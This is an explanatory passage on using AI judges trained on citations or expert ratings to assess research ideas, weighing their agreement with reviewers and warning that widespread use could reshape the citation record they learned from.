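Citations and expert opinion agree in clear cases. Scientific Judge was trained only on citations, yet it picked the submission that conference reviewers had rated higher 88.5% of the time. However, Tong and colleagues took these submissions from the top and bottom tenth of each year, and the ratings typically differed by about 6 points on a 10-point scale. The choices were closer in Fan and colleagues' experiment, and there Scientific Judge was a worse starting point for learning individual taste than a judge that applied a rubric.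 The scores were 0.644 and 0.667, so this is only weak evidence that citations are a poor guide to what a particular scientist wants to work on.

Experts' opinions of an idea can also differ from how well it does in an experiment. Zhong and colleagues describe earlier studies in which experts rated language models' ideas above people's, but the advantage narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out. A program trained on the experts' first ratings would have learned to prefer ideas that look good before they are tested. When an experiment can answer a question, the result should therefore count for more than experts' predictions, but someone still has to decide which questions deserve an experiment.

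Using a program to make that decision could also change the citation record it learned from. If many laboratories chose projects with a judge trained on citations, more people would work on the subjects it rates highly, and they would cite one another. The judge would then predict citations more accurately, even if its taste had not improved.
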